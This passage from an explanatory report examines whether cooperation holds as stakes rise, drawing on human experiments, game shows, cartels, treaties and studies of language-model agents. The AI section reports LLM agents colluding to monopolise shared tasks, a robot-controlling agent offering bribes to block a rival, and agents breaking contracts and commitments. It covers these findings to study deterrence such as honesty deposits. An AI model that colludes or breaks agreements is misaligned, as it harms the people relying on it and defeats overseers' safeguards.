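In both experiments, people cooperated more when mutual defection paid less, which left them more to gain together by cooperating. Larger stakes can therefore encourage cooperation if they make it more valuable to both sides. But when a joint project becomes ten times as useful, the temptation to exploit it may grow just as much, and participants respond to both changes.

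### Seeing small and large sums side by side

Gächter and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the results depend on whether people play more than one game. Playing several games makes the changing payoff more noticeable. Participants may also guess what the experimenters are testing and feel they ought to respond, or they may learn from practice even without hearing the results.

An experiment near Tokyo varied the whole sum within a small range and found a much stronger effect. Each of its 479 participants, aged 20 to 59, played with 300, 800 and 1,500 yen (about $2.50 to $12.50). Each time, they could keep the money or give it to a partner, who would receive twice as much. When both players chose at the same time, 84.6% gave away the 300 yen, and the rate fell steeply as the sum increased. About three-quarters of those who kept the 1,500 yen had given away the 300.

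The same thing happened when these people decided how to respond to a partner who had already given. That decision carried no risk, so a wish to test partners while mistakes were cheap would not explain it. The researchers instead favoured the explanation that people like to think of themselves as decent and prefer to act decently when it costs little. Someone who has just given away 300 yen may find it easier to keep 1,500.

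Most of the same people also played a separate game in which they could give away any part of 1,000 yen, and on average they gave 32%. Of the 151 people who gave nothing in that game, 71.5% had given away the 300 yen when they could compare sums, 49.0% the 800 and 24.5% the 1,500. The 40 people who gave away all 1,000 yen had hardly responded to the size of the sum when they could compare.

The adults always saw the sums in increasing order, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to the decline. In a follow-up, 162 students played 30 rounds with 100, 200 or 400 yen in random order, and their cooperation also fell sharply as the sum increased. The students treated 400 yen as the large sum, although it was more than the adults' small sum. Cooperation depended on how a sum compared with the others a person had seen.

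This matters when stakes grow over time, because a supplier whose contracts increase from 1,000 to 100,000 sees both sums, as the Tokyo participants did. If the supplier behaves especially well on the small contracts because good behaviour costs little there, the buyer will expect too much of it on the large ones. In the models of parties that wait for the stakes to rise, a hostile partner builds up trust on purpose, but an ordinary person who behaves well when it costs little could leave the same record without planning to deceive anyone.

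The result may not apply to contracts that grow over years, because the experiments showed people different sums within a single session, where the contrast is obvious. The researchers also doubted that people would behave this way about something of supreme value. Few people would pay a small sum to save a mouse and then feel free to let a person die because saving them cost more.

### Prizes on television

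Game shows have offered much larger sums than researchers can usually afford. In the final of *Golden Balls*, broadcast in Britain from 2007 to 2009, two contestants secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) examines the decisions of 574 finalists. The jackpots ranged from less than £3 to £100,150, averaging £13,416, with a median of £4,300. Median gross earnings in Britain were then £397 a week, so about half the jackpots were worth more than ten weeks' pay.

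Overall, 53% of finalists chose to split, but 73.4% did so for jackpots of up to £500. The share fell to about 45% as jackpots grew, with no clear further change above about £1,500. A prize of £500 is more than a week's median pay and far more than most laboratories offer, yet contestants behaved as if it were little money. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts" because they would matter in everyday life but look trivial beside the tens of thousands of pounds that contestants had hoped to play for.

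They tested this explanation using the way the show built its jackpots. Before the final, the host announced the largest possible jackpot. The contestants then drew five balls, most of which added money, while some divided the running total by ten. Two pairs could therefore end up with the same jackpot after hearing very different maximums. In early episodes, doubling the announced maximum raised the probability of splitting by about 12 percentage points for the same actual jackpot. The effect disappeared in later episodes, probably because contestants who had watched the show already knew what a normal jackpot was.

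Another show, *Deal or No Deal*, supports the idea that people judge a sum of money against the other sums in play. Contestants who had recently had a chance at hundreds of thousands of euros took risks with thousands as if the money hardly mattered. Researchers then copied the show in a classroom in two versions, with average prizes of €40 and €400. Within each version, players became more cautious as the sums grew, but they behaved much the same in both versions despite the tenfold difference in prizes.

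If people judge stakes relative to their setting, an experimenter can't find the sum at which cooperation begins to fail in one setting and apply it to another. The contestants' threshold of roughly £500 to £1,500 comes from a show with an average jackpot of £13,416. In a business that routinely handled millions, people might treat £13,416 as a small sum too.

The cooperation rate of about 45% at large jackpots could mean that nearly half of people won't steal from a partner for any sum the show could offer. But only 38 finalists played for more than £50,000, so the true rate at those jackpots could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, and a moderate decline at the very top would be easy to miss.

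The rules also made splitting less risky than cooperating in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A contestant who expected the other to steal would get nothing either way, so they could split without losing any money and look good on television. Some of the people who split may have expected the other to steal and wanted to protect their reputations. Van den Assem and colleagues note that a television audience could also encourage stealing, since nobody wants millions of viewers to see them being fooled.

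The finalists had talked to each other beforehand, which anonymous laboratory players usually can't do. About half explicitly promised to split, and they were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so. But finalists were no more likely to split when their opponent had promised to. They were about 21 points less likely to split if their opponent had earlier voted to remove them from the show, although only 28 finalists were in that position.

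Stakes seem to have mattered less on other shows. Pairs on the American show *Friend or Foe* played for about $3,500 on average under similar rules. Van den Assem and colleagues report that analyses by List and by Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues found almost no relationship between the prize and cooperation. On a Dutch show with a median prize of €1,683, Belot and colleagues found some evidence that contestants cooperated more when the prize was larger.

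One possible reason is that contestants on *Friend or Foe* built up their prize by answering trivia questions, while the jackpot on *Golden Balls* depended mostly on luck. People who are good at trivia may differ from others in income or education. If they also tend to be more cooperative, the larger prizes would go to more cooperative pairs, which would hide a fall in cooperation caused by the money itself. *Golden Balls* is therefore the better test, although its contestants could influence the jackpot a little by voting out players with low-value balls.

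### Lies and lost wallets

On television everyone finds out who stole, but in a common experiment people can lie without being caught. They roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but can compare the whole group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying, and this share hardly changed as the sums rose from a few cents to about $50. The probability of detection in these studies is zero, so the incentive constraint fails at every stake and conscience accounts for nearly all the honesty.

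Honesty can increase with the sum at stake. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at places such as banks, hotels and post offices in 40 countries, and recorded whether the employee who took each wallet contacted its owner. Employees did so for 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also used wallets with about $94. The rate in those countries was 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

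An employee who kept the larger sum gained more, but the owner also lost more. The researchers tested whether concern for the owner mattered by leaving the key out of some wallets. A key is worthless to the finder but valuable to the owner, and employees reported wallets with a key more often. They also seem to have disliked thinking of themselves as thieves, which was easier to avoid if the wallet they failed to return contained no money.

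The wallet results fit the finding by Baader and colleagues that people cooperate more when betrayal would do more harm. They also suggest that guilt can grow as fast as the stakes when the victim is easy to picture, since keeping a wallet with $94 in it takes money from one identifiable person. Someone who exploits a blockchain may take the same amount from each of a million strangers, or profit from a falling price without knowing who lost. If guilt depends on picturing the victim, it might grow much more slowly than the gain in those cases, but the wallet experiment can't test this.

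### Games with several rounds

Repetition changes the effect of larger sums, because players can learn and because later rounds give them something to lose. In Clark and Sefton's experiment, people played repeatedly with changing partners and cooperated less over time. If the stakes in such a game rose a little every round, cooperation would fall even if nobody cared about the stakes. This is why the random order in the Japanese student experiment matters, and why the other experiments that varied payoffs within a session usually didn't tell players the results until the end.

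Larger sums may also make people think harder. In the centipede game, players take turns deciding whether to end the game with the larger share of a pot or pass and let it grow. Suppose the first player can take 3 and leave 1, and each pass doubles both amounts and gives the other player the choice. The second player could then take 6 and leave 2, and after another pass the first could take 12 and leave 4. Whoever has the last turn will take the larger share, so the player before them should stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to the first turn. Two players who reason this way end up with 3 and 1, although both would get more if they trusted each other for a few turns.

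People often pass anyway. Parco, Rapoport and Stein had seen this trust largely disappear in an earlier experiment that combined three players, repeated rounds, changing partners and unusually high stakes. They couldn't tell how much the money had contributed, so in *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust* (2002) they ran the game again for smaller sums. Kocher and colleagues cite the results as evidence that stakes matter.

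The centipede game may be more sensitive to stakes than a single prisoner's dilemma because its temptation is harder to see. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a hypothesis by Smith and Walker that thinking takes effort, so people do more of it when more money depends on the answer and then behave more as the theory predicts. Anyone can see that stealing a jackpot pays more than splitting it, but it takes several steps of reasoning to work out that the first player in a centipede game should end it on the first turn, and players may only bother if the pot is large. Participants in mechanisms whose weaknesses are hard to find could likewise be cooperating at low stakes partly because nobody has looked closely for a way to cheat.

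Raising the stakes from one round to the next can also help cooperation. Andreoni and Samuelson (2005), in *Building rational cooperation*, used a two-round prisoner's dilemma to test the theory of starting small. As the theory predicts, the results were best when most of the money was in the second round. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, later let the players choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds.

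### How large the sums were

The largest jackpot on *Golden Balls* went to a trainee accountant who stole £100,150 from a partner who had chosen to split. She got £50,075 more than she would have by splitting, or about $88,000, nearly two and a half years of median British pay. In the high-stakes version of the Cape Town game, a student who kept every token gained about $12.

The theory of blockchain security deals with much larger sums. In Budish's base case, Bitcoin's mining rewards deter attacks worth up to $5 million, which is 57 times the accountant's gain. If an attacker would also lose its specialised machines, the limit rises to $12.5 billion, more than 140,000 times her gain. No experiment has tested people's scruples with sums this large, so Rabin's prediction that fairness gives way at very large stakes could be correct even though none of the data show it.

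The gap can be smaller per person. A team of 20 who shared $5 million would receive $250,000 each, less than three times the accountant's gain. But unlike a contestant, the team's members have agreed in advance to cheat and don't have to face the people they rob. They are also unlikely to be typical, because one willing group is enough to attack an open network, however honest everyone else is. If 45% of people would refuse to steal for any sum, an attacker could recruit from the other 55%.

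In the theory of repeated dealings, the largest round that cooperation can survive is a multiple of the usual round. In the earlier example of two firms with a discount factor of 0.9, that limit was 4.5 times the usual size. Because the limit is relative, an experimenter could test it for a few dollars per person. One-off games between strangers can't test it, however large the prizes, because the players have no future business to lose.

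## Experiments with AI agents

A ten-round game between two AI agents costs a cent or two, so researchers can vary the payoffs far more than they can with people. Han and colleagues ran 12,000 such games for less than $160, and their largest payoffs were 100,000 times their smallest. The agents were large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The payoffs were numbers in the agents' instructions, and the agents received no money.

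### Multiplying every payoff

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (December 2025) and the larger study by Han and colleagues (first released in January 2026) both use a ten-round prisoner's dilemma framed as a criminal interrogation. The payoffs are penalties of 10, 6, 2 and 0, which the models are meant to keep as low as possible. Each cell lists the row player's penalty first.

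| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

Defecting earns a player 2 more points than cooperating against a cooperator, and 4 more against a defector. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change the best choice for a player that tries only to maximize its points.

The December study multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 and 10 and ran 40 games per setting in English and Vietnamese. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Overall, the models defected most at the smallest scale and behaved much the same at the other two. In Vietnamese, Claude seemed to misread the smallest penalties and try to maximise them.

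Han and colleagues used ten multipliers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and added French, Chinese and Arabic. Their main results cover five newer models. Each model played 200 games against itself at each multiplier, for a total of 2,000. The table shows how often the models cooperated at six of the ten multipliers.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 45% | 44% | 41% | 40% |
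| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 58% | 63% | 66% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 77% | 75% | 73% | 68% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 49% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 41% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 81% | 88% | 65% | 87% |

No model's cooperation collapses as the numbers in the table grow. Between the multipliers of 1 and 1,000, average cooperation across the five models stays at about 60%, although GPT's rises by 8 percentage points and Gemini's falls by 9. The largest changes are at the bottom of the scale, where every number in the table is 1 or less.

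The results also vary with the language of the prompt. Grok's cooperation rate rises from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at a multiplier of 10 in English, and from 39% to 69% in Chinese. The languages aren't directly comparable, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward.

### What a change in behaviour shows

GPT and Grok cooperated more when every payoff grew by the same factor, so something besides the ratios between the payoffs was affecting their choices. A fixed reluctance to betray a partner, like a person's fixed guilt about breaking a promise, would not explain this result, because it predicts less cooperation as the stakes grow.

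Grok's results are also hard to explain as a consistent response to larger penalties. Its cooperation falls from 88% to 65% when the multiplier rises from 10 to 100, then returns to 87% at 1,000.

The models' response to simple instructions is another reason for caution. Each prompt described the model as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, but Qwen and Grok never did. Across all scales, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police, because the story was about an interrogation.

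The researchers offer several explanations for the effect of scale. The story and the personality line stay the same while the numbers change, so the models may weigh the numbers differently against the text. Models also process decimals below 1 differently from whole numbers, although a small test suggests that formatting alone doesn't explain the effect. Writing the same payoffs with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini's cooperation by about 1 percentage point, while raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10. The companies' training methods may matter, or the models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

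It also doesn't test whether the prospect of future dealings sustains cooperation. The prompt states that there will be ten rounds, so a selfish player who reasons backwards from the last would defect in every round, at any scale. Most of the models also did not retaliate strongly. Grok was about 69 percentage points more likely to cooperate if it had cooperated in the previous round, but only 19 points more likely if its partner had. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had done so. A player who defected against such partners would lose much less future cooperation than the theory of repeated games assumes.

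Larger payoffs can also affect cooperation through selection, even if no individual agent responds to them. Han and colleagues simulated a population in which agents copy others who earn more, and are more likely to do so the larger the difference in earnings. In one version of the rule, an agent copies another that earns 2 points more 55% of the time. If all payoffs are ten times as large, the difference is 20 points and the probability is 88%. When payoffs were scaled up enough, agents that always defect made up more than 90% of the population in all 80 versions of the simulation. Companies that replaced their AI agents more quickly when more money was at stake could produce a similar result, unless something else made defection unprofitable.

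### Deposits against collusion

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an "honesty deposit", which every agent posted at the start and lost if caught colluding. Ten simulated agents chose tasks from a shared pool, and each completed task paid 100. Groups of two to five agents could collude to keep tasks for themselves or block the others' way. A member of a colluding group could report it anonymously and collect the other members' deposits, so a larger deposit increased both the penalty for collusion and the reward for betraying the group.

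With no deposit, all three models colluded every time.

| Deposit | Collusion rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% for all three models |
| 500 | 53% for ChatGPT-5.4 |
| 1,000 | 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% for DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| 2,000 | 0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 |

The last result is for a model that always gives its most likely answer. Developers often allow some randomness. With a moderate amount, DeepSeek's collusion rate fell below 5% only at a deposit of 2,500. At the highest randomness setting tested, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring all three models' collusion rates close to zero. An agent that sometimes acts at random is harder to deter because some of its choices don't depend on the deposit.

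Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least 2,000, or 20 times the pay for one task. They also derive a formula. In the worst case, two agents take all $M$ tasks between them and make a profit of $u$ on each, so each earns $Mu/2$. Reporting the other must pay at least as much as this, which requires a deposit of

$$D \ge \frac{Mu}{2}$$

Larger groups need smaller deposits, because each member's share of the profit is smaller and an informer collects more deposits. With 1,000 tasks and a profit of 100 on each task, two colluders would need deposits of 50,000 each, while five would need 5,000 each.

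The researchers describe their recommended deposit as consistent with the formula, but it is 1/25 of the worst-case amount unless the profit per task is far below 100. It was also less than a third of what an honest agent earned in the simulation, which was about 7,000 in total. The colluders may have gained much less than the worst case allows. The models may also have reacted to the threat of a penalty without calculating whether collusion would still be profitable.

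Other versions of the experiment partly support the second possibility. Without a reward for informers, DeepSeek's collusion rate fell as the deposit increased, then rose again to 53% at a deposit of 4,000. A larger penalty should never make collusion more attractive to an agent that weighs gains against losses. Removing the informers' anonymity also weakened the scheme, raising DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 from 63% to 85%.

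The experiment kept the task reward at 100, so it varied the loss from cheating but not the gain. If only the ratio between them mattered, doubling every task's pay while keeping the deposit at 2,000 would have the same effect as halving the deposit to 1,000, and DeepSeek's collusion rate would rise from zero to 63%. But the payoff-scaling results show that ratios alone don't determine what language models do, so testing this prediction would require a separate experiment.

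The deposit also relies on a form of outside enforcement by an honest manager, who checks every report and orders the confiscation. The colluding agents have no power over the manager. This is a much easier setting for a deposit than a blockchain where attackers control two-thirds of the votes.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with three robots controlled by language models. Two were arms competing to pick up red blocks, and the third was a small car that could get in their way. Without the deposit scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profits to block the other arm, and the car tried to start a bidding war between the arms. With the scheme, the agents avoided collusion, and some looked for chances to report the others.

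### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms for cooperation across four games, using six language models. The models could play the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's history, sign a contract or let a mediator choose for them. In single games without these mechanisms, the models defected throughout. Contracts and mediators restored cooperation best, and repetition worked much less well when the partners kept changing.

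The baseline differs sharply from the cooperation rates of 27% to 91% that Han and colleagues found across all their scales. Their games lasted ten rounds and included a story and a personality for the agents, so the two results don't contradict each other. But an agent that defects whenever no mechanism is in place has no other reason to cooperate if the mechanism becomes too weak.

A larger payoff for defecting affects contracts and mediators differently. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Tewolde and colleagues, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract makes any player who defects pay the other 2. Defecting on a cooperator then brings 1 instead of 3, so both players do better by cooperating. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rises from 3 to 10, defecting brings 8 even after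 the payment, and the contract fails. To restore cooperation, the players would have to raise the payment above 8, and the defector would need enough money to pay it.

A mediator can avoid this problem. Suppose it promises to cooperate for both players if both hand over their decision, and to defect for anyone who hands it over alone. If one player hands over their decision, the other gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by staying out and defecting. Neither can exploit a cooperator, so raising the payoff for doing so from 10 to 10,000 wouldn't change their choice. This works only if the mediator keeps its promise, and a larger prize gives someone more reason to bribe or hack it.

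Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if agents with higher payoffs became more common. Cooperation increased with the mechanisms in place and decreased without them. This kind of selection favours whichever behaviour earns the higher payoff.

In an earlier project, Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, tested commitment devices with Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Flashbots' *FRP-38* reports that the devices greatly increased cooperation in simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Results were mixed in a harder game, in which agents harvest apples and taking too many leaves fewer for later. GPT-4 sometimes agreed to contracts that restricted picking while it stood among plenty of apples, then picked them anyway and incurred the penalty. The contract worked as designed, but the agent had either misjudged what it was agreeing to or failed to keep to it. Higher stakes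 would increase the losses from such mistakes without making the agent any better at avoiding them.

The Flashbots agents chose from a fixed set of contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents write their own contracts before a trading game begins, some in ordinary language and others in a form that a program can enforce. Ordinary language lets them cover more situations, but they may disagree later about what they promised. Another benchmark, *M3-BENCH* (2026), includes a task in which each side posts a deposit of 2 and loses it if it breaks the agreement. Varying that deposit, or the gain from breaking the agreement, would directly test the incentive constraint.

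How often a model breaks its promises in one game is a poor predictor of how often it will break them in another. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often groups of identical models broke their commitments over ten rounds. Llama broke 98% of them in a game about sharing a restaurant bill and 10% in a game about sharing a natural resource. In a public goods game, GPT's rate fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last. The rate can fall without an increase in cooperation, because an agent can also avoid breaking promises by promising less.

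### Changing the temptation

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* did vary the gain from cheating in a second experiment. Three models played a public goods game in which each could put 10 points into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided it equally.

| Multiplier | Gain from keeping the 10 points | Each player's profit if all contribute |
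|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 0.3 | 19 |

The models generally contributed more at higher multipliers, in both English and Vietnamese. Higher multipliers reduce the temptation not to contribute, which could explain the increase, but they also raise the benefit of cooperating, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

No experiment with language models seems to have raised only the temptation, as Gächter and colleagues did with people, although such experiments would be cheap to run. Researchers could keep the deposit at 2,000 in the collusion game, raise the pay for each task in steps, and record the pay at which each model starts to collude. Repeating the experiment with every number multiplied by ten would show whether that threshold depends on the ratio of pay to deposit or on the size of the numbers.

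Larger sums can also make an agent less willing to trust others. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) asked three models how much they would invest with a partner who might not return the money. From low to high stakes, trust scores fell from 79% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 58% to 33% for Gemini 2.0. DeepSeek-V3 scored 75% at both low and high stakes and 65% in between. These were the models' answers before any attempt to build trust. The declines resemble those among villagers in Bangladesh, who sent a smaller share of larger sums. A model has no savings to protect, but it may have learned from human writing that people should be careful with large investments.

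### Numbers in a prompt

A language model loses nothing when a prompt gives it a penalty of 10,000. The penalty matters only to the extent that the model follows the instruction to keep penalties low, and that instruction is the same whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000. A deployed agent that manages its owner's account would also learn about the stakes from text, and it would not keep the money. The prompts could therefore imitate deployment reasonably well if models treat fictional and real sums alike, but the payoff-scaling studies do not test this.

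The models may also recognise the game from the interrogation story, since their training data probably includes many explanations of what the players should do. Tewolde and colleagues found that models justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest and strategic reasoning. A model that recognises the game might give the textbook answer in an experiment but miss a similar temptation in a long business negotiation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) disguised the game as a choice between blue and yellow, and most of their five small models cooperated far more often than people did.

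The age and size of the models also limit the conclusions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 were already old by 2026, and GPT-4o is not a good guide to newer systems. Han and colleagues updated their study with models available in August and September 2026, but several were small, inexpensive versions, and the Grok version did not reason at length before answering. The collusion study used stronger models. More capable agents could be better at calculating when the gain from defecting exceeds the deposit. They would then behave more as the theory predicts and defect more often when the deposit is too small.

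Copies of one model may also respond to rising stakes more uniformly than people do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the same networked prisoner's dilemma that people had played in an earlier experiment. In a network where most players had four neighbours, people cooperated 37% of the time on average, and agents running the closest-matching model cooperated 29% of the time. The standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents. In a less regular network, the standard deviations were nearly equal, at 16 points for people and 15 for agents.

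If copies of a model share nearly the same threshold for cheating, they would all start cheating at about the same time, without the early cases that give warning in a more varied population.

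## Records of cartels and treaties

Companies and governments have often been able to gain a fortune by breaking a promise, a temptation that experimenters can't afford to offer. Companies in a cartel agree to keep prices high instead of competing. Most cartels are illegal today, so their members can't ask a court to enforce the agreement, and governments can seldom rely on one to punish treaty violations. If cooperation without outside enforcement fails as the gain from defection rises, the records of cartels and treaties should contain examples.

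Many cartels have lasted for years. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compared studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s and found average lifetimes of 3.7 to 10 years. Many broke up within a year, while a few lasted decades. For comparison, 61.5% of new American firms closed within five years. But average lifetimes don't show how tempted members were to cheat, so studies that follow an industry as its market grows and shrinks are more useful.

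### Price wars in booms

Rotemberg and Saloner predict that colluding firms will lower their prices in a boom. Many economists believed the opposite, that price wars break out in slumps, and cement was a standard example. Rotemberg and Saloner used yearly American data from 1947 to 1981 and found that when the economy grew by an extra percentage point, growth in the real price of cement was about 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. They did not control for the industry's capacity, but they thought it unlikely that firms would build enough new plants in a boom to push prices down.

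They also used Bresnahan's study of American car prices. In 1955, the economy grew by 7% and car production rose by 45%. A model of competing firms fitted that year's prices, while a model of colluding firms fitted prices in 1954 and 1956, when the economy hardly grew. It looks as if carmakers stopped colluding during the boom and then resumed, but the evidence covers only one boom.

*Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, which covers a wider range of American manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. However, prices in industries with high profit margins were more likely to move against the business cycle, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts. Firms may therefore respond to a larger temptation to cheat by giving up some profit instead of abandoning cooperation.

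### The railway cartel

The most closely studied case is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the cartel's prices. He found that they couldn't and that the railways had switched between colluding and competing.

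Rotemberg and Saloner compared Porter's results with two influences on demand for rail transport. Demand was higher when ice closed the Great Lakes to the ships that competed with the railways, and it was higher after a large harvest. In the table, a higher breakdown index means the railways kept to their agreement less.

| Year | Breakdown index | Days the lakes were closed, April to December | National grain harvest (1880 = 100) |
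|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 35 | 100 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 69 | 76 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 35 | 100 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 58 | 97 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 58 | 110 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 61 | 111 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 50 | 105 |

The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, which Rotemberg and Saloner describe as years of high demand. They attribute the peace of 1883 to its harvest, which was 12% smaller than that of 1884. But 1881 had the smallest harvest of all, so it counts as a year of high demand only because the lakes were closed for so long. With just seven years and two measures of demand, it is easy to find an explanation that fits.

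Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, in which booms tempt firms to undercut each other, against Green and Porter's, in which firms mistake an unexpected fall in sales for cheating. He estimated several models of how the cartel's behaviour changed over time and found some support for Green and Porter's theory, which can explain the price wars without a boom.

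Expectations about future profit may also have mattered. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that the coming reopening of the lakes helped explain when the cartel cut its official rates. The railways knew they would soon lose business to ships, so they had less to lose by cheating. Unexpected changes in demand and the arrival of new railways also helped explain the cuts.

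The railways' finances provide another explanation. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares the railways with a cartel of express delivery companies that had no breakdowns in the same period. The railways had large debts, while the express companies were all creditors. The paper argues that indebted firms are less likely to sustain a cartel, but two cartels in different businesses are limited evidence for this.

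### Petrol prices and expected demand

A boom that people expect to continue raises future profits as well as the immediate temptation to cheat. Levenstein and Suslow point out that the same kind of theory can then predict price wars in downturns. A good test must therefore separate current demand from expected demand.

Borenstein and Shepard (1996), in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, used 72 months of data on petrol sales and prices in 43 American cities to compare retail margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price. Controlling for current demand and costs, they found that margins were higher when demand was likely to rise the next month, as the theory of repeated dealings predicts.

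Borenstein and Shepard (1993) estimated the size of the effect in an earlier version covering 59 cities. A 10% rise in expected demand was associated with a margin about 3.7% higher, and a 10% rise in the expected wholesale price with a margin about 3.7% lower. Either change would move a 10-cent margin by less than half a cent. The result supports the theory's account of what restrains sellers, but it comes from small adjustments and doesn't show what would happen if the temptation suddenly grew much larger.

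### Other reasons cartels break up

Levenstein and Suslow find that cheating breaks up cartels only occasionally. The more common causes are competition from new firms and failure to agree on new terms when conditions change. High prices attract outsiders, so larger profits can destroy a cartel even if no member cheats. Successful cartels also monitor their members through joint sales agencies or regular reports instead of relying on punishment alone. Monitoring makes cheating more likely to be detected and price wars less necessary.

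### Treaties that ask for little

Governments comply with most of their treaties, and punishment is rare. Scholars of the managerial school concluded that enforcement matters little and that governments should treat violations as problems to solve together. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but dispute this conclusion.

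Downs and colleagues start by noting that governments choose which treaties to sign and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break. They compare governments to school orchestras that rehearse less and switch to easier music, so that someone who counted only the wrong notes would conclude that rehearsals make no difference.

To account for how demanding a treaty is, researchers look at its "depth", meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done anyway. A government that signs a shallow treaty has little to gain by breaking it, so it may comply even if nobody would punish a violation.

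A deeper treaty can bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. In the approximation that Downs and colleagues use, the gain from cheating grows with the square of the agreed tariff cut, so doubling the cut quadruples that gain. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than 37.19%.

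Deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement, and a high compliance rate may only mean that governments avoided the treaties they couldn't enforce. For example, there might be 100 possible treaties, with gains from cheating of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and any government that cheats might expect to lose 20. If governments sign only the 20 treaties where the gain from cheating is no more than the expected loss, they will comply with every treaty they signed. They would still have an incentive to break any of the other 80.

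Treaty records have a selection problem. The treaties that exist are not a random sample of those governments could have signed, so a good record at low stakes is weak evidence about cooperation at high stakes. More observations of shallow treaties would not help, since they would also come from the low-stakes part of the range.

### What happened when treaties asked for more

Several well-known treaties were shallow by this measure. The American–Soviet arms agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at about the existing level, and its successor allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues also point out that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals associated with the Montreal Protocol came before it was ratified.

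Trade agreements and their enforcement both grew stronger over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members had authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in 1995, approves retaliation automatically unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have accepted deeper commitments without this change. But governments negotiated the commitments and the enforcement rules at the same time, so the timing alone can't prove that one depended on the other.

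The regulation of oil tankers provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. Between 1954 and 1978, tankers discharged three to more than thirty times the legal limit of oil at sea. A new agreement then required them to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the equipment was expensive. But a missing tank is also much easier to detect than a discharge in the open ocean, so we can't tell from this case how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from stronger punishment.

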